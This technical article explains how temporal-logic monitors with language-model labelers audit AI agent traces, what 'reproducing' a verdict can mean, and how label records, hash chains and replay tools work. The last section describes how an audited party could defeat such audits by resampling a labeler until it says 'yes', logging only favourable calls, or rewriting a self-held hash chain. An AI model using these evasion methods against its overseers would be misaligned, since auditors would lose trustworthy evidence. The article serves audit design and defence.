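# Recording or recomputing model-made labels when auditing AI agent traces

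## How a temporal-logic verdict on an agent trace is produced

An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools. It looks up an order, cancels a flight or sends a payment by writing a structured call, which ordinary software then executes. Companies have rules for such work, and many of them govern the sequence of steps. The retail policy in *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, requires the agent to list the details of any cancellation, modification, return or exchange and to "obtain explicit user confirmation (yes)" before it changes the database. The airline policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025) has much the same clause for flight bookings. Nobody can tell from the database change alone whether the agent followed the rule, because any evidence of that is earlier in the log.

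In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call rules of this sort temporal safety policies and argue that current guardrail systems fail to prevent violations of them. Runtime verification, a method for checking rules about order, existed well before language-model agents. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart describe the standard procedure in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*. Someone writes the rule as a formula, and software translates the formula into a small program, called a monitor, that checks whether one execution of the system satisfies or violates the rule. The monitor can check an execution live or from a recording, and an audit uses a recording. The method needs no model of the system's internal workings, so an auditor can apply it to an agent whose code and weights are secret.

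### Traces, propositions and labels

A temporal-logic verdict is based on a trace, the ordered log of the messages an agent receives and sends, its tool calls and the tool results, divided into steps. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026), which ran monitors over stored logs from three public benchmarks, defines a trace in nearly these terms and leaves out the model's internal reasoning. The designer decides where one step ends and the next begins. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) counts one input and the output that follows it as a step, but a designer could also count each message and each tool call as a separate step.

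A formula cannot work on raw text. It works on atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about one step: "the agent called the refund tool", or "the customer accepted the fee". Whatever decides which propositions hold at a step is the labeler, and its answer for one proposition at one step is a label. Alamdari and colleagues define the labeler as a function

L : (I × O)⁺ → 2^P

where I is the set of possible inputs, O the set of possible outputs and P the list of propositions. In words, L takes the whole trace up to the current step and returns the propositions that hold there. The definition is silent on how L works. Alamdari and colleagues count classifiers, unit tests, human feedback and language models as possible labelers.

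Labeling reduces the log to a sequence of small sets of labels. One log in STAC, a collection of recorded attacks on agents, has four calls: a database search, a read, a call named `confirm_for_deletion` and a delete. Kekatos and colleagues drop the search and the read, label the third call an "approval" event and the fourth a "destructive action" event, and feed those two events to the monitor. Because the approval comes first, the monitor raises no alarm. Another STAC log is reduced to a single event, a data export, with no approval, so the monitor raises an alarm. In both cases the monitor uses only the events, not the text they came from.

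### The formula

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, goes back to a 1977 paper by Amir Pnueli. It adds operators about order to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" (written →). Rules like the ones above need very few of them:

- **G** φ ("always"): φ holds at the current step and at every later step.
- **F** φ ("eventually"): φ holds at the current step or at some later step.
- **O** φ ("once"): φ holds at the current step or held at some earlier step.

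Suppose a shop charges a fee for refunds and wants a customer message accepting the fee to come before every refund call. As a formula:

G(refund → O accepted)

Under one such rule, the agent may call the refund tool only if the customer accepted the fee at that step or an earlier one. Kekatos and colleagues use the same form, "always" combined with "once", to require an approval before any destructive action, such as a deletion or cancellation. "Eventually" expresses duties the agent has yet to fulfill. For example, Alamdari and colleagues use G(invoice → F paid) for the rule that any valid invoice received must eventually be paid. The formula sets no deadline, so payment after a minute and payment after four months both comply.

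The refund formula is probably cruder than the rule a shop manager has in mind. Under the formula, an acceptance never lapses, so if a customer agrees and then writes "actually, no, leave it", the refund may still go ahead. One acceptance also covers every later refund, including refunds on other orders. Designers can prevent an acceptance from carrying over to other orders by tying each proposition to a particular object. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) does this for business travel, with a system that checks an agent's tool calls against a company manual while the agent works. The agent must check the distance before it books, and a check for Toronto–Chicago does not permit a booking for Toronto–Montreal.

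Translating a manual into a correct formula is itself hard. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of language-model translations into a formal planning language kept the original meaning. An auditor can reproduce a verdict perfectly and still have checked the wrong rule. The formula above works, though, when there is a single refund, a single fee and no change of mind.

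### Three verdicts

LTL formulas describe runs that go on forever, and a log stops. Bauer and colleagues deal with the mismatch by asking what could still happen. Their monitor gives one of three verdicts on a finite trace:

- satisfied, if every possible continuation of the trace satisfies the formula;
- violated, if no possible continuation does;
- not yet decided, in all other cases.

Bauer and colleagues call a verdict "inconclusive" when it is not yet decided, because later events could still make it true or false. The term does not refer to doubt about the labels.

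The verdict on the refund rule settles early. Once the customer has accepted, "once accepted" stays true at every later step, so no later event can break the rule and the verdict is "satisfied" from then on, even if no refund follows. If a refund call comes before any acceptance, the verdict is "violated", and a later apology or acceptance cannot change it. For the invoice rule, the three-valued verdict stays "not yet decided" however long the log grows, because any finite log could continue with every invoice being paid or with a new invoice that is never paid.

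For a closed log, where nothing more can happen, designers may prefer a two-valued reading that treats the last step as the end. Dantas and colleagues define satisfaction this way, and Anand and colleagues also use finite-trace semantics. Under this reading, an invoice still unpaid at the last step breaks its rule, and a log with neither an acceptance nor a refund satisfies the refund rule because no refund occurred. The two readings can differ only when a log ends with the rule still undecided.

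### What the log contains and what someone has to judge

To check whether an agent called the refund tool, one line of code compares the tool name recorded in the log with the word "refund". *AgentLTL* (2026) describes a framework that builds its rules from facts like this. Its constraints refer directly to tools and their typed arguments, and the recorded call and its response determine whether each constraint holds. Anyone who runs the comparison again on the same log gets the same answer.

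The log has no field for whether the customer accepted the fee, but sometimes a customer's reply is so plain that a search for the word "yes" would correctly detect agreement. In an airline conversation reproduced in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026), the assistant names the reservation and asks the customer to reply "yes", and the customer writes "Yes, please go ahead and cancel reservation 3RK2T9".

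Suppose a customer writes "fine, whatever, just do it". "It" could mean the refund with the fee, or the refund the customer originally asked for if they skipped the sentence about the fee. One reader might see grudging consent while another thinks the customer has stopped reading, and I doubt that a longer rulebook would make them agree in every case.

Alamdari and colleagues point out that a single message often gives only a partial view of a proposition, so a labeler may also need some of the earlier messages. The part of the trace shown to the labeler is its labeling context, and changing that context can change the label for the same words. Tool results can also be difficult to label. In Anand and colleagues' travel example, a distance check returns free text, and the labeler has to map that text to one entry in a short list, such as "at least 500 km", or to none.

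Some designers keep propositions about meaning out of the system. Kekatos and colleagues exclude policies that judge free text from their monitors, and they detect approvals by keyword. They replayed runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents. These runs contain no approval events, so "approved" was never true and every risky call broke the rule. The monitors raised an alarm on 36 of 123 harmless runs. They acknowledge that a plain list of risky tools would have produced the same verdicts.

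### Why designers split the work

The other option is to use a language model, most simply by giving it the whole log and the rule and asking for a verdict. Anand and colleagues object that such judgments can be unreliable because language models are stochastic, though they also note that hard-coded checks cannot interpret natural-language tool outputs. Alamdari and colleagues add that models get worse at judging rules about order as the relevant events move further apart. They instead have the model label events and use a monitor to check the pattern of events. Ferrando's *Watchdogs and Oracles* argues for a similar pairing, in which runtime verification can act as a guardrail for language models, since they are good at recognizing patterns and handling natural language but remain error-prone. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes another such system, TemporalGuard,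 which turns the messages of a conversation into atomic propositions and checks rules about the past over them.

The model only has to label individual messages, for example by deciding whether one message accepts a fee. The monitor keeps track of the labels, so the model doesn't have to remember at step 400 whether somebody agreed to something at step 12. Alamdari and colleagues prove that when their method reports a violation, no continuation of the trace could satisfy the formula, provided that the labeler assigns every relevant proposition and never a wrong one. A language model can't guarantee that accuracy when it labels a message like "fine, whatever, just do it".

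### The refund example

Suppose that message, "fine, whatever, just do it", is step 2 in a trace of four steps. Steps 1 and 3 are also customer messages, and step 4 is the agent's refund call. A language model with a fixed prompt has labeled the three messages no, yes and no for "accepted". The "no" at step 3 means only that the third message does not accept the fee, not that it withdraws the acceptance at step 2. Code reads "refund" from the tool name.

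The monitor for G(refund → O accepted) has three states:

- **Not yet accepted.** The monitor starts here, with the verdict "not yet decided". A step labeled "accepted" moves it to the accepted state. A refund call without that label moves it to the violated state. Anything else leaves it where it is.
- **Accepted.** The verdict is "satisfied", and the monitor never leaves.
- **Violated.** The verdict is "violated", and the monitor never leaves.

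Bauer and colleagues describe a monitor with the same structure for a C++ program that must not start a thread before it has finished initializing. The two diagrams match if "refund" replaces the thread start and "accepted" replaces the end of initialization.

| Step | Event | refund | accepted | State after the step | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | customer message | no | no | not yet accepted | not yet decided |
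| 2 | "fine, whatever, just do it" | no | yes | accepted | satisfied |
| 3 | customer message | no | no | accepted | satisfied |
| 4 | refund call | yes | no | accepted | satisfied |

Step 1 doesn't change the monitor's state. At step 2, the "yes" label moves the monitor to the accepted state, which fixes the verdict as "satisfied". Step 3 and the refund call at step 4 have no effect, because the monitor has already recorded an acceptance. The verdict therefore depends on one label for five of the customer's words.

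Bauer and colleagues' construction yields a deterministic monitor, with exactly one next state for each state and set of labels. The labels no, yes, no followed by the refund call therefore always produce "satisfied". The labeler, however, is a language model. It assigns probabilities to possible next words, and the software around it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question about the same message can get a different answer. Anand and colleagues list this among the limitations of their own system, where the labeler adds "a layer of variability". If the model answers "no" at step 2 on a second run, the monitor is still in its starting state when the refund call arrives, and the verdict is "violated", even though the log, formula and monitor are unchanged.

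## What it can mean to reproduce a verdict

Suppose a company reports that its agent complied with the refund rule, and two auditors check the report. One runs the monitor on the saved labels and gets "satisfied". The other has the language model label the three customer messages again, gets "no" each time, and reaches the verdict "violated". Neither auditor has made a mistake, because they tested different claims about the same verdict.

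### Three claims

A verdict is the monitor's output for a formula and a sequence of labels:

v = V(φ, ℓ)

Here φ is the formula, ℓ is the sequence of labels and V is the monitor. V is deterministic, but a language model's labels are random draws. The labeling context, the prompt, the model and its settings determine the probability of each label. Alamdari and colleagues write their labeler as a function with one answer per history, which describes a keyword search exactly but only approximates a language model that samples its labels. In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) treat each run of a labeling task as one draw from a distribution.

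An auditor can easily change that distribution by accident. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) ran agents repeatedly on invented financial cases. The logs recorded a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models, but the requests had left out that setting, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. Anyone who trusted the log and repeated the runs at zero might have sampled from a different distribution. Labels can also affect each other. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera suggest showing the model its earlier labeling decisions to keep any single phrasing of the prompt from mattering too much. In an audit with that design, a different answer at step 2 changes the model's input at step 3.

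Now write r for the recorded labels, ℓ′ for labels freshly drawn from the same labeler, and ℓ* for the true labels. Someone who says that the reported verdict v "reproduces" may be making any of these claims:

- The recheck claim, V(φ, r) = v. The recorded labels give the reported verdict.
- The rerun claim, Pr[V(φ, ℓ′) = v] ≥ 1 − ε. Fresh labels give the reported verdict with high probability, where ε is the risk of a different verdict that the auditor will accept.
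- The truth claim, V(φ, ℓ*) = v. The true labels give the reported verdict.

An auditor tests the recheck claim by running the monitor again on the recorded labels. One run is enough because the refund monitor has no unsaved inputs. This is an advantage, since even fixed code can be hard to repeat when it depends on something nobody saved. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed the code from 71 failed agent runs in AppWorld, a benchmark built on simulated apps. With the declared settings restored, 42 of the 71 passed their checks against the original run. Also resetting the random-number generator before each interaction raised that number to 68.

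To test the rerun claim, the auditor needs to rerun the same labeler on the same trace more than once. Khatchadourian works through a case in which independent trials return one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. The chance that k trials all agree is 0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ, which is 73% for three trials and about 43% for eight. An auditor who stops after three reruns will usually see no disagreement, even though one answer in ten differs, so a rerun result means little without the number of reruns.

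Checking the truth claim requires a comparison with labels that the auditor has good reason to trust. Alamdari and colleagues had such labels because their agents worked in simulated environments, where code reads the true propositions from the simulation's state at each step. They ran their monitor on those perfect labels and scored every other method against the result. An auditor of the refund rule has no such code for "accepted", so a different model or a person has to relabel the same trace.

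Relabeling tests the truth claim only if the new labels are more trustworthy than the old ones. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera cite an audit of ten widely used benchmark test sets that found an average of at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. People had used those labels to rank models. Where careful readers disagree, as they may over step 2, ℓ* may not exist until whoever wrote the rule says what counts as accepting.

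### How the claims come apart

The rows below use the refund example to show each claim failing while the other two hold. In every row, the company has reported "satisfied", and the labeler always answers "no" at steps 1 and 3, which is correct. The percentages are invented.

| Recorded label at step 2 | Chance of "yes" on a rerun | Did the customer accept the fee? | Recheck claim | Rerun claim | Truth claim |
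|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 99% | no | holds | holds | fails |
| yes | 10% | yes | holds | fails | holds |
| no | 99% | yes | fails | holds | holds |

In the top row, the customer who said "just do it" had skipped the sentence about the fee and wanted the refund they had originally asked for. The labeler classifies that reply as consent nearly every time, so an auditor could rerun it repeatedly and keep getting the same wrong verdict.

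The customer in the middle row read about the fee and grudgingly agreed by replying "whatever", which the labeler usually classifies as a refusal to answer. In the company's run, the labeler happened to return the rare "yes", so the company's verdict is right by luck. Most auditors who rerun the labeler will wrongly accuse the company of a violation.

The bottom row shows a bookkeeping error. Somebody ran the labeler twice, copied the verdict from one run into the report and saved the labels from the other. A recheck exposes the mismatch. Reruns and trusted labels would both support the reported verdict, so neither would reveal that the file behind it is wrong.

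A verdict can also repeat while the labels under it change. If a rerun gives no, no, yes, the monitor reaches its accepted state at step 3, still ahead of the refund call, and returns "satisfied" again, but the verdict now depends on a different message. Khatchadourian describes a similar case in an agent's own behavior. Given a record with a negative trade price, the agent returned "quarantine" in all three trials but called the tool for escalating to a human in only one. Some of those "quarantine" decisions may have been defaults, because the software filled in "quarantine" whenever it could not find a valid decision in the agent's answer to a task of this type, and the logs do not distinguish defaults from real answers. A labeling program that turns unreadable answers into "no" would likewise make its labels look more stable than they are.

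Timoneda and Vallejo Vera use a looser standard than the rerun claim, under which a replication succeeds when it recovers the same distribution of results. A labeler that answers "yes" at step 2 in 60% of runs this year and 60% next year meets this standard, even though the verdict on this customer's refund comes out "violated" in 40% of runs. The standard suits their purpose of estimating quantities from many texts, but it doesn't help someone disputing a single refund.

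### The ACM's definitions

Computer scientists have official terms for repeated results. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), their main professional society, awards badges to papers whose results other people have confirmed. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) defines the terms for badges issued since May 2020. ETAPS, a group of European software conferences, is one of the bodies that adopted ACM's scheme, and it still bases its badges on that version.

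| Term | Who repeats the work | What a computational experiment has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | same team, same setup | a researcher can reliably repeat her own computation |
| Reproducibility | different team, same setup | an independent group gets the same result with the author's artifacts |
| Replicability | different team, different setup | an independent group gets the same result with artifacts it developed itself |

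In 2020 ACM swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replicability" to match how other sciences use the terms, but not everyone follows the new definitions. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera use "replicability" when the data, code and model all stay the same, which is close to what ACM now calls reproducibility.

A company that reruns its own labeler seems to test repeatability, and an outside auditor who reruns it with the company's prompt and model seems to test reproducibility. Relabeling with a different model is closest to replicability, but an auditor who keeps the company's prompt and formula has not developed everything independently.

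ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), which describes the earlier version of the badges, defines artifacts to include digital objects that the experiment generated, so saved labels are artifacts. An outside auditor who only rechecks those labels has therefore obtained the same result with the author's artifacts and can call the verdict reproduced without rerunning the labeler. In the case of the customer who agreed grudgingly, that auditor and one who reran the labeler would report opposite findings, and both would be using ACM's term correctly.

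The ACM rules also don't require identical results. Results have to agree within a tolerance suited to the type of experiment, and the differences should not change a paper's main claims. A tolerance works for a rate, such as the share of 10,000 conversations that broke a rule, but not for a single verdict that is either "satisfied" or "violated". *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark that uses a language model to score answers, rescored three models five times each and called the metric "highly reproducible" because average scores moved by at most 0.0017. Yet between 10% and 14% of the 9,045 individual items did not get the same score in all five runs, so the description is fair for the average but would mislead anyone who cared about one item.

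Reruns by outside researchers do not always meet ACM's condition that the measuring system stay the same, either. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat 18 software-engineering studies that had used OpenAI's models. Only five studies came with complete, working materials, and the researchers could not fully reproduce any of those five. They conclude that their own work fits neither ACM's definition of reproducibility nor its definition of replicability, partly because the models may have changed since the original studies.

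None of ACM's terms covers the truth claim, because all three concern agreement between one result and another. Researchers who code texts by hand have a set of terms that does. In Klaus Krippendorff's scheme, as summarized in *Reliability and Validity*, stability means that one coder gives the same text the same code twice, reproducibility means that independent coders agree, and accuracy means that the codes match a given standard. These correspond closely to rerunning, relabeling and comparing with trusted labels. In *intercoder agreement with atlas.ti*, Krippendorff ranks accuracy as the strongest evidence but recommends measuring agreement between coders, because trusted standards are rarely available. An auditor of the refund rule will often have to settle for measuring agreement too.

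### Recalculation and reperformance

Financial auditors distinguish recalculation, which resembles a recheck, from reperformance, which resembles a rerun. The PCAOB, the board that oversees auditors of US public companies, defines recalculation in its audit evidence standard, *AS 1105*, as "checking the mathematical accuracy of information". In reperformance, the auditor independently carries out a procedure or control that company staff originally performed.

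Recalculation works for a column of invoice totals partly because the auditor can trace each total to an invoice, whereas a "yes" at step 2 traces back to a model's reading of five words. Recalculation alone also isn't enough under the standard, because auditors who rely on information the company produced must also test its accuracy and completeness, or test the company's controls over it. Labels from a company's own labeler look very much like such information, so an auditor who successfully rechecked them would still have most of the work to do.

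The comparison with reperformance fails when the results differ. If a clerk matched an invoice to a purchase order and the auditor cannot, somebody made an error or a document has changed. But a labeler can answer "yes" on Monday and "no" on Tuesday even when both runs follow the procedure exactly. The PCAOB tells auditors who find inconsistent evidence to do whatever is necessary to resolve the matter. More reruns would measure the inconsistency more precisely but would not show whether the customer agreed.

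Reperformance is also supposed to be independent. An auditor who sends the company's prompt to the company's model runs the procedure independently, but the judgment still comes from the same prompt and model. The PCAOB warns that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. For example, if a labeler mistakes impatience for consent, rerunning it a thousand times does not correct the error.

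The same standard's rules for a company's specialist, such as an outside appraiser, are a better guide to the truth claim. The auditor looks into the specialist's qualifications and ties to the company, tests the company data the specialist used, and evaluates the assumptions and methods. The rules do not call for asking the specialist the same question twice. The standard defines a specialist as a person or firm, so the rules as written do not cover a language model, but they rightly focus on whether the judgment deserves trust.

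### What an audit report has to name

Papers on AI agents often use "replay" where an auditor might write "reproduce", but they use it to mean different things. In *The Log is the Agent* (2026), replay is a recheck that serves the model's saved responses from the log, and a strict mode of it "proves reproducibility". Khatchadourian uses the same word for executing the agent again, which is a rerun. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026), on agents that develop trading strategies, combines the two. Its replay runs the validation and backtesting software again but reuses the saved proposal from a language-model judge. Replay succeeded for all 44 records, which is good evidence of careful record-keeping but not that the judge would make the same proposal twice.

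Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, calls the word "overloaded" and splits it into four modes, each with its own guarantee. Exact mode calls the same model again. Mocked mode uses the model's saved responses and is the only mode that is deterministic by construction. Semantic mode allows a different model and compares the outputs by meaning. Forensic mode executes nothing and presents the record for inspection. For a labeler, exact mode would be a rerun, mocked mode a recheck and semantic mode a relabel.

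"The verdict was reproduced" has the same problem, and it matters more here because the reader of an audit report probably wants to know whether the customer agreed. The easiest way to make this statement true is a recheck, which succeeds whenever the company saved the right file. A company could therefore truthfully report that the verdict was reproduced even if the customer never saw the fee.

Some papers already specify what others can reproduce from their work. *Pollard* (2026), which describes a control system for agents, says that others can audit every reported total from its records, but that new runs on a hosted model would be new random experiments. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026) claims only "analysis-level reproducibility" because its public files leave out the raw prompts and responses. An audit report on the refund could be just as specific by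 stating that the monitor returned "satisfied" on the stored labels and in 12 of 20 reruns of the labeler, and that no person has yet read step 2.

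## The case for recording every label as evidence

An audit report can state what the monitor returned on the original labels only if someone stored them. One reason to store every label is that each is an event that can affect what happens next. When the labeler answered "yes" for step 2, that answer moved the monitor to its accepted state. If the monitor was running live and could block refunds, the answer also led the shop to pay the refund.

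Rerunning the labeler cannot recover that event. Suppose an auditor runs it on step 2 another twenty times and gets "yes" twelve times and "no" eight times. This shows roughly how the labeler tends to answer, but either answer could have reached the monitor in the original run, and more reruns wouldn't show which one did.

Paxman, a program that plans and executes tasks, can call a remote language model whose output varies from one call to the next, so it stores the actual output "as evidence". Its replay uses the stored output instead of calling the model again, as does the replay in *The Log is the Agent*.

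*Repair or Resample?* (2026), on debugging systems made of several models, lists four conditions for an exact replay: the task, code and configuration stay fixed; the code between model calls is deterministic; the log contains every response that affects the system's state; and the replay checks each stored response's position and request before using it. None requires the live model to be deterministic. The refund monitor is built to meet the second condition, and the other three require only bookkeeping.

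Recording every label takes little time or storage. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a measurement of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes for each entry in a tamper-evident log. A trace of 400 steps with five propositions would therefore need 2,000 records and about one megabyte, not counting the text of the prompts. The 2,000 model calls that produced the labels almost certainly took more time and computation than recording them would.

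### One record, field by field

The table shows a record for step 2, with invented values. For each field, the last column gives a question that nobody could answer later without it.

| Field | Entry for step 2 | Question that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Position | trace 0417, step 2, "accepted", first attempt | Which message does this label belong to, and had the company asked before? |
| Labeling context | steps 1 and 2 | Did the model see the earlier message or only the five words? |
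| Rendered prompt | full text, ending "Does the last message accept the refund fee? Answer yes or no." | What question did the model answer? |
| Model identifier | labeler-large | Which model did the company request? |
| Version the endpoint reported | labeler-large, August 2026 | Did the provider put a new model behind the same name? |
| Decoding settings | temperature 1 requested, 1 sent; at most 50 tokens | Would a rerun draw from the same distribution? |
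| Raw output | "Yes" | Did the model answer "yes", or did the parser misread something else? |
| Parsed label | yes | What did the monitor receive? |
| Token probabilities | "Yes" 0.61, "No" 0.38 | How close was the model to the other answer on this call? |
| Time | 2 September 2026, 14:03:22 UTC | Did the label exist before the refund, or before the complaint? |
| Parser version | 1.4 | Would today's parser get the same label from the same text? |
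| Formula version | refund rule, version 3 | Which rule did the verdict apply to? |

The raw output and the parsed label will usually agree. But a parser that searches for the word "yes" would mislabel "Yes, the customer is impatient, but that isn't consent to a fee" as consent. An auditor with only the parsed label would blame the model for the parser's mistake, or never notice it.

The rendered prompt is the text the company sent, with the customer's messages and any dates filled in. A template and its version number can't replace it, because the same template produces a different prompt if somebody changes the code that selects the messages. The reported model version is weaker evidence, since the auditor has to trust the provider's report, and proving that a named model produced an output requires other methods. Khatchadourian recommends storing both the settings requested and the settings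 actually sent, which is sensible given the missing temperature setting in those financial experiments. The random seed is also worth storing, but Khatchadourian warns that it doesn't guarantee that a remote service will repeat its answer.

Even a complete record of the prompt may differ from what the model read, because some providers shorten or rewrite a long context on their own servers. *Deterministic LLM replay (hermetic by default)*, from the documentation of Bernstein, a program that coordinates agents, describes a journal that stores every such change the provider reveals. The journal also records, for each provider, whether Bernstein can observe these changes at all. Without that record, an auditor who found no entries couldn't tell whether the provider had changed nothing or Bernstein had been unable to observe the changes.

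Storing every prompt inside every record would repeat much of the conversation hundreds of times. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* proposes keeping the full content in a separate store and putting only its hash in the record. A hash is a short value computed from a text that changes if the text does. The full text must still be stored somewhere, because nobody can reconstruct a prompt from its hash.

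Some monitors already keep part of this record. The monitor by Alamdari and colleagues returns a witness that stores the labels with each change to the formula. *SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes replayable witnesses that link an alarm to the messages behind it.

### The recheck, step by step

An auditor with these records can recheck the refund verdict as follows.

1. Collect the trace, the label records and the prompt template, along with the formula, parser and monitor in the versions that the company used.
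2. Verify that nobody has altered the records since the company wrote them. In a hash chain, each record includes the hash of the one before, so the auditor recomputes the hashes from the first record onward. The verifier in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) returns the number of entries checked and the position of the first mismatch.
3. Confirm that each of the three customer messages has a record for "accepted".
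4. Rebuild each prompt from the template and the labeling context, and compare it with the stored prompt.
5. Run the parser on each raw output and compare the result with the parsed label.
6. Read "refund" from the tool names in the trace.
7. Run the monitor on the labels and compare its state and verdict after every step with the reported ones.

The procedure involves no model calls, and for the refund example it returns "satisfied" again. Comparing every step also catches errors that don't change the final verdict, such as a "yes" attached to the third message by mistake.

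Step 3 prevents a worse mistake. If the record for step 2 is missing and the software treats a missing label as "no", the monitor returns "violated", and the company is accused of a violation because a file was lost. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, considers a similar case, in which a server loses its log of approvals during a storage migration. Zhao advises reporting the lost log as a record-keeping failure, separately from the verdict, because an approval missing from the records may still have been given.

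The same stored outputs are useful for testing corrections. *Chronicle* (2026) describes a tool that takes some responses from the recording and runs changed code live, so developers can try a fix on a past failure. An auditor who found the faulty parser described above could run a corrected one on last year's raw outputs. *Faramesh* (2026), on authorizing agents' actions, similarly re-evaluates old requests under new policies without rerunning the agent's reasoning.

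This works only if the log contains everything the changed rule needs. *RagHarnessDebugger* (2026) counts a replay as supported only when the recorded outputs cover every dependency of the alternative decision. Suppose the shop decides that a customer can withdraw an acceptance. The new formula needs labels for "withdrawn", and nobody asked the model for them at the time. The auditor can get those labels now, but a verdict that depends on them is no longer a recheck.

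Recording a label does not make it correct. If the labeler makes an error, the log preserves it and every recheck repeats it. Zhao lists rules about meaning among the things that cannot be checked even with such records. This is a reason not to rely on a recheck alone, but the record is still worth keeping because it lets a person read exactly what the model read at step 2, correct the label and run the monitor again. If the company had kept only the verdict, nobody could tell which of the three messages the labeler had taken for an acceptance.

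### Tools that replay recorded outputs

Developers built many existing replay tools for debugging, but a recheck needs the same mechanism. Mudasiru (2026), in *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems*, presents agrepl, which puts a proxy between an agent and the network. The proxy stores every exchange with a model or other service, and agrepl later serves the stored responses with the network cut off. Mudasiru reports a replay fidelity of 1.0 across 250 replays of five workloads, with the median step taking 98.3% less time. According to agrepl's project page, "Replay is a lookup, not a re-execution." The perfect score therefore shows that the lookup works, and it would be the same for a model that never gave the same answer twice.

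Bernstein looks up each recorded response using a key computed from the model, the prompt, the provider, the temperature and the maximum output length. If any of these differs from the recording, the replay finds no match and stops with an error. *Pollard* also has a strict mode that fails on a missing result without calling the model. Bernstein users can turn off the error, in which case a missing response produces a warning and a live call. An auditor who used that setting could reach a verdict based partly on the company's labels and partly on new ones.

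Changing the key can make old recordings useless. An earlier version of Bernstein computed its key from only the model and the prompt. After the developers added the other three settings, strict replay could no longer match any recording made before the change, and the documentation tells users to run the original workload again. This takes a developer who is testing code a little time and money, but an auditor loses the evidence because the second run produces new labels. Warlock.js' *Record / replay testing* describes a safer design that stores the full request in the recording, so developers can compute new keys if the format changes.

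A key can also be too sensitive. In the replay tool that tya5 documents, the key covers every message sent to the model, including a field with the current date and time. An auditor who renders the prompt again next week will get no match, even though the question and the customer's words are the same. The agrepl roadmap lists "fuzzy" matching of requests, which might help with debugging, but in an audit it could attach a label to a prompt that the model never saw. For label records, it is safer to look up the response by trace, step and proposition, and then compare the full request as a separate check.

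Looking up labels by position also handles repeated messages. If a customer writes "ok" twice and the labeler sees one message at a time, the two requests are identical but the labels may differ. Bernstein handles repeats by returning the stored responses in their original order. That works for a whole trace, but an auditor who replayed only the second half would get the first "ok" label for the second "ok".

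Other tools replay a ledger of decisions. The software in kpifinity's *Deterministic replay* re-evaluates old ledger entries and compares the new verdicts with the recorded ones. For entries that a language model evaluated, it checks the hashes and the signature on the stored transcript without running the model again. Thymos' *Ledger verification* describes a similar limit. Its replay can check sequence numbers, signatures and rule versions, but it doesn't derive the model's decisions again.

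Both are sensible designs, but the summary of a replay can mislead. A sample report in kpifinity's documentation covers 500 entries. The software replayed 462, which all matched, and skipped 38. The report is marked clean, and the documentation suggests attaching a clean report to a regulatory submission. The sample explains only one of the skipped entries, which a model had evaluated under an older version of the software. Anyone who receives such a report should check the number of skipped entries first, since those may be the ones where a model had to judge what somebody meant.

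### Asking until the answer is "yes"

A company could also query the labeler repeatedly and keep the answer it likes. If the labeler answers "yes" at step 2 with probability p on each independent call, the chance of at least one "yes" in k calls is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A labeler that answers "yes" one time in ten has a 65% chance of giving at least one "yes" in ten calls and a 90% chance in 22. The company saves the record of the call that returned "yes" and deletes the others. Every field in the saved record except the attempt number is genuine, and the recheck succeeds.

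To make this harder, the company can commit to its method before it labels anything. It puts the prompt template, model, settings, parser and formula in one file, along with a rule for which answer counts, such as "the first readable one", and gives the auditor the file's hash. The company can keep the file private until the audit, but it can't change the file without changing the hash. Zhao's definition of an auditable claim is similar. It requires the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who wrote them, and the decision rule to be fixed before anyone reaches a verdict.

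A commitment stops the company from switching prompts afterward, but it doesn't make the prompt fair. The company may have tried thirty prompts on old conversations and committed to the one that led the model to find consent most often. The auditor can at least read that prompt and object to it.

The company also has to log every call, including failed ones and retries, and chain the records by hash:

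hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the i-th record, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ joins two pieces together. If somebody edits the record for step 2, its hash changes, and so does every later one. The chain should also cover the time of each call. Bernstein leaves timestamps out of its hashes so that two identical runs produce the same final hash, which helps with debugging. In an audit, though, leaving them out would let somebody change a label's recorded time from after the complaint to before it without breaking the chain.

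A chain that stays on the company's own server offers limited protection, because the company can rewrite every record and compute all the hashes again. *Pollard* and *aiAuthZ* (2026), a paper describing an authorization system for agents, both acknowledge that only a copy of the latest hash held elsewhere can expose a complete rewrite. *aiAuthZ* suggests keeping that copy in storage that nobody can overwrite or in a public log.

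Even an outside copy can't reveal a call that the company never logged. One company could ask the model once and get "yes", while another asks 22 times and logs only the last call, which also returned "yes". Both could hand over identical files with valid hashes, so no test of the files could tell them apart. Zhao proves more generally that if a violation could occur without changing the independent records, signing or hashing a company's own entries can't justify concluding that it complied. Zhao also cites an experiment in which researchers inserted 28 omissions and fabrications into an agent's records. A hash chain over the agent software's own log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

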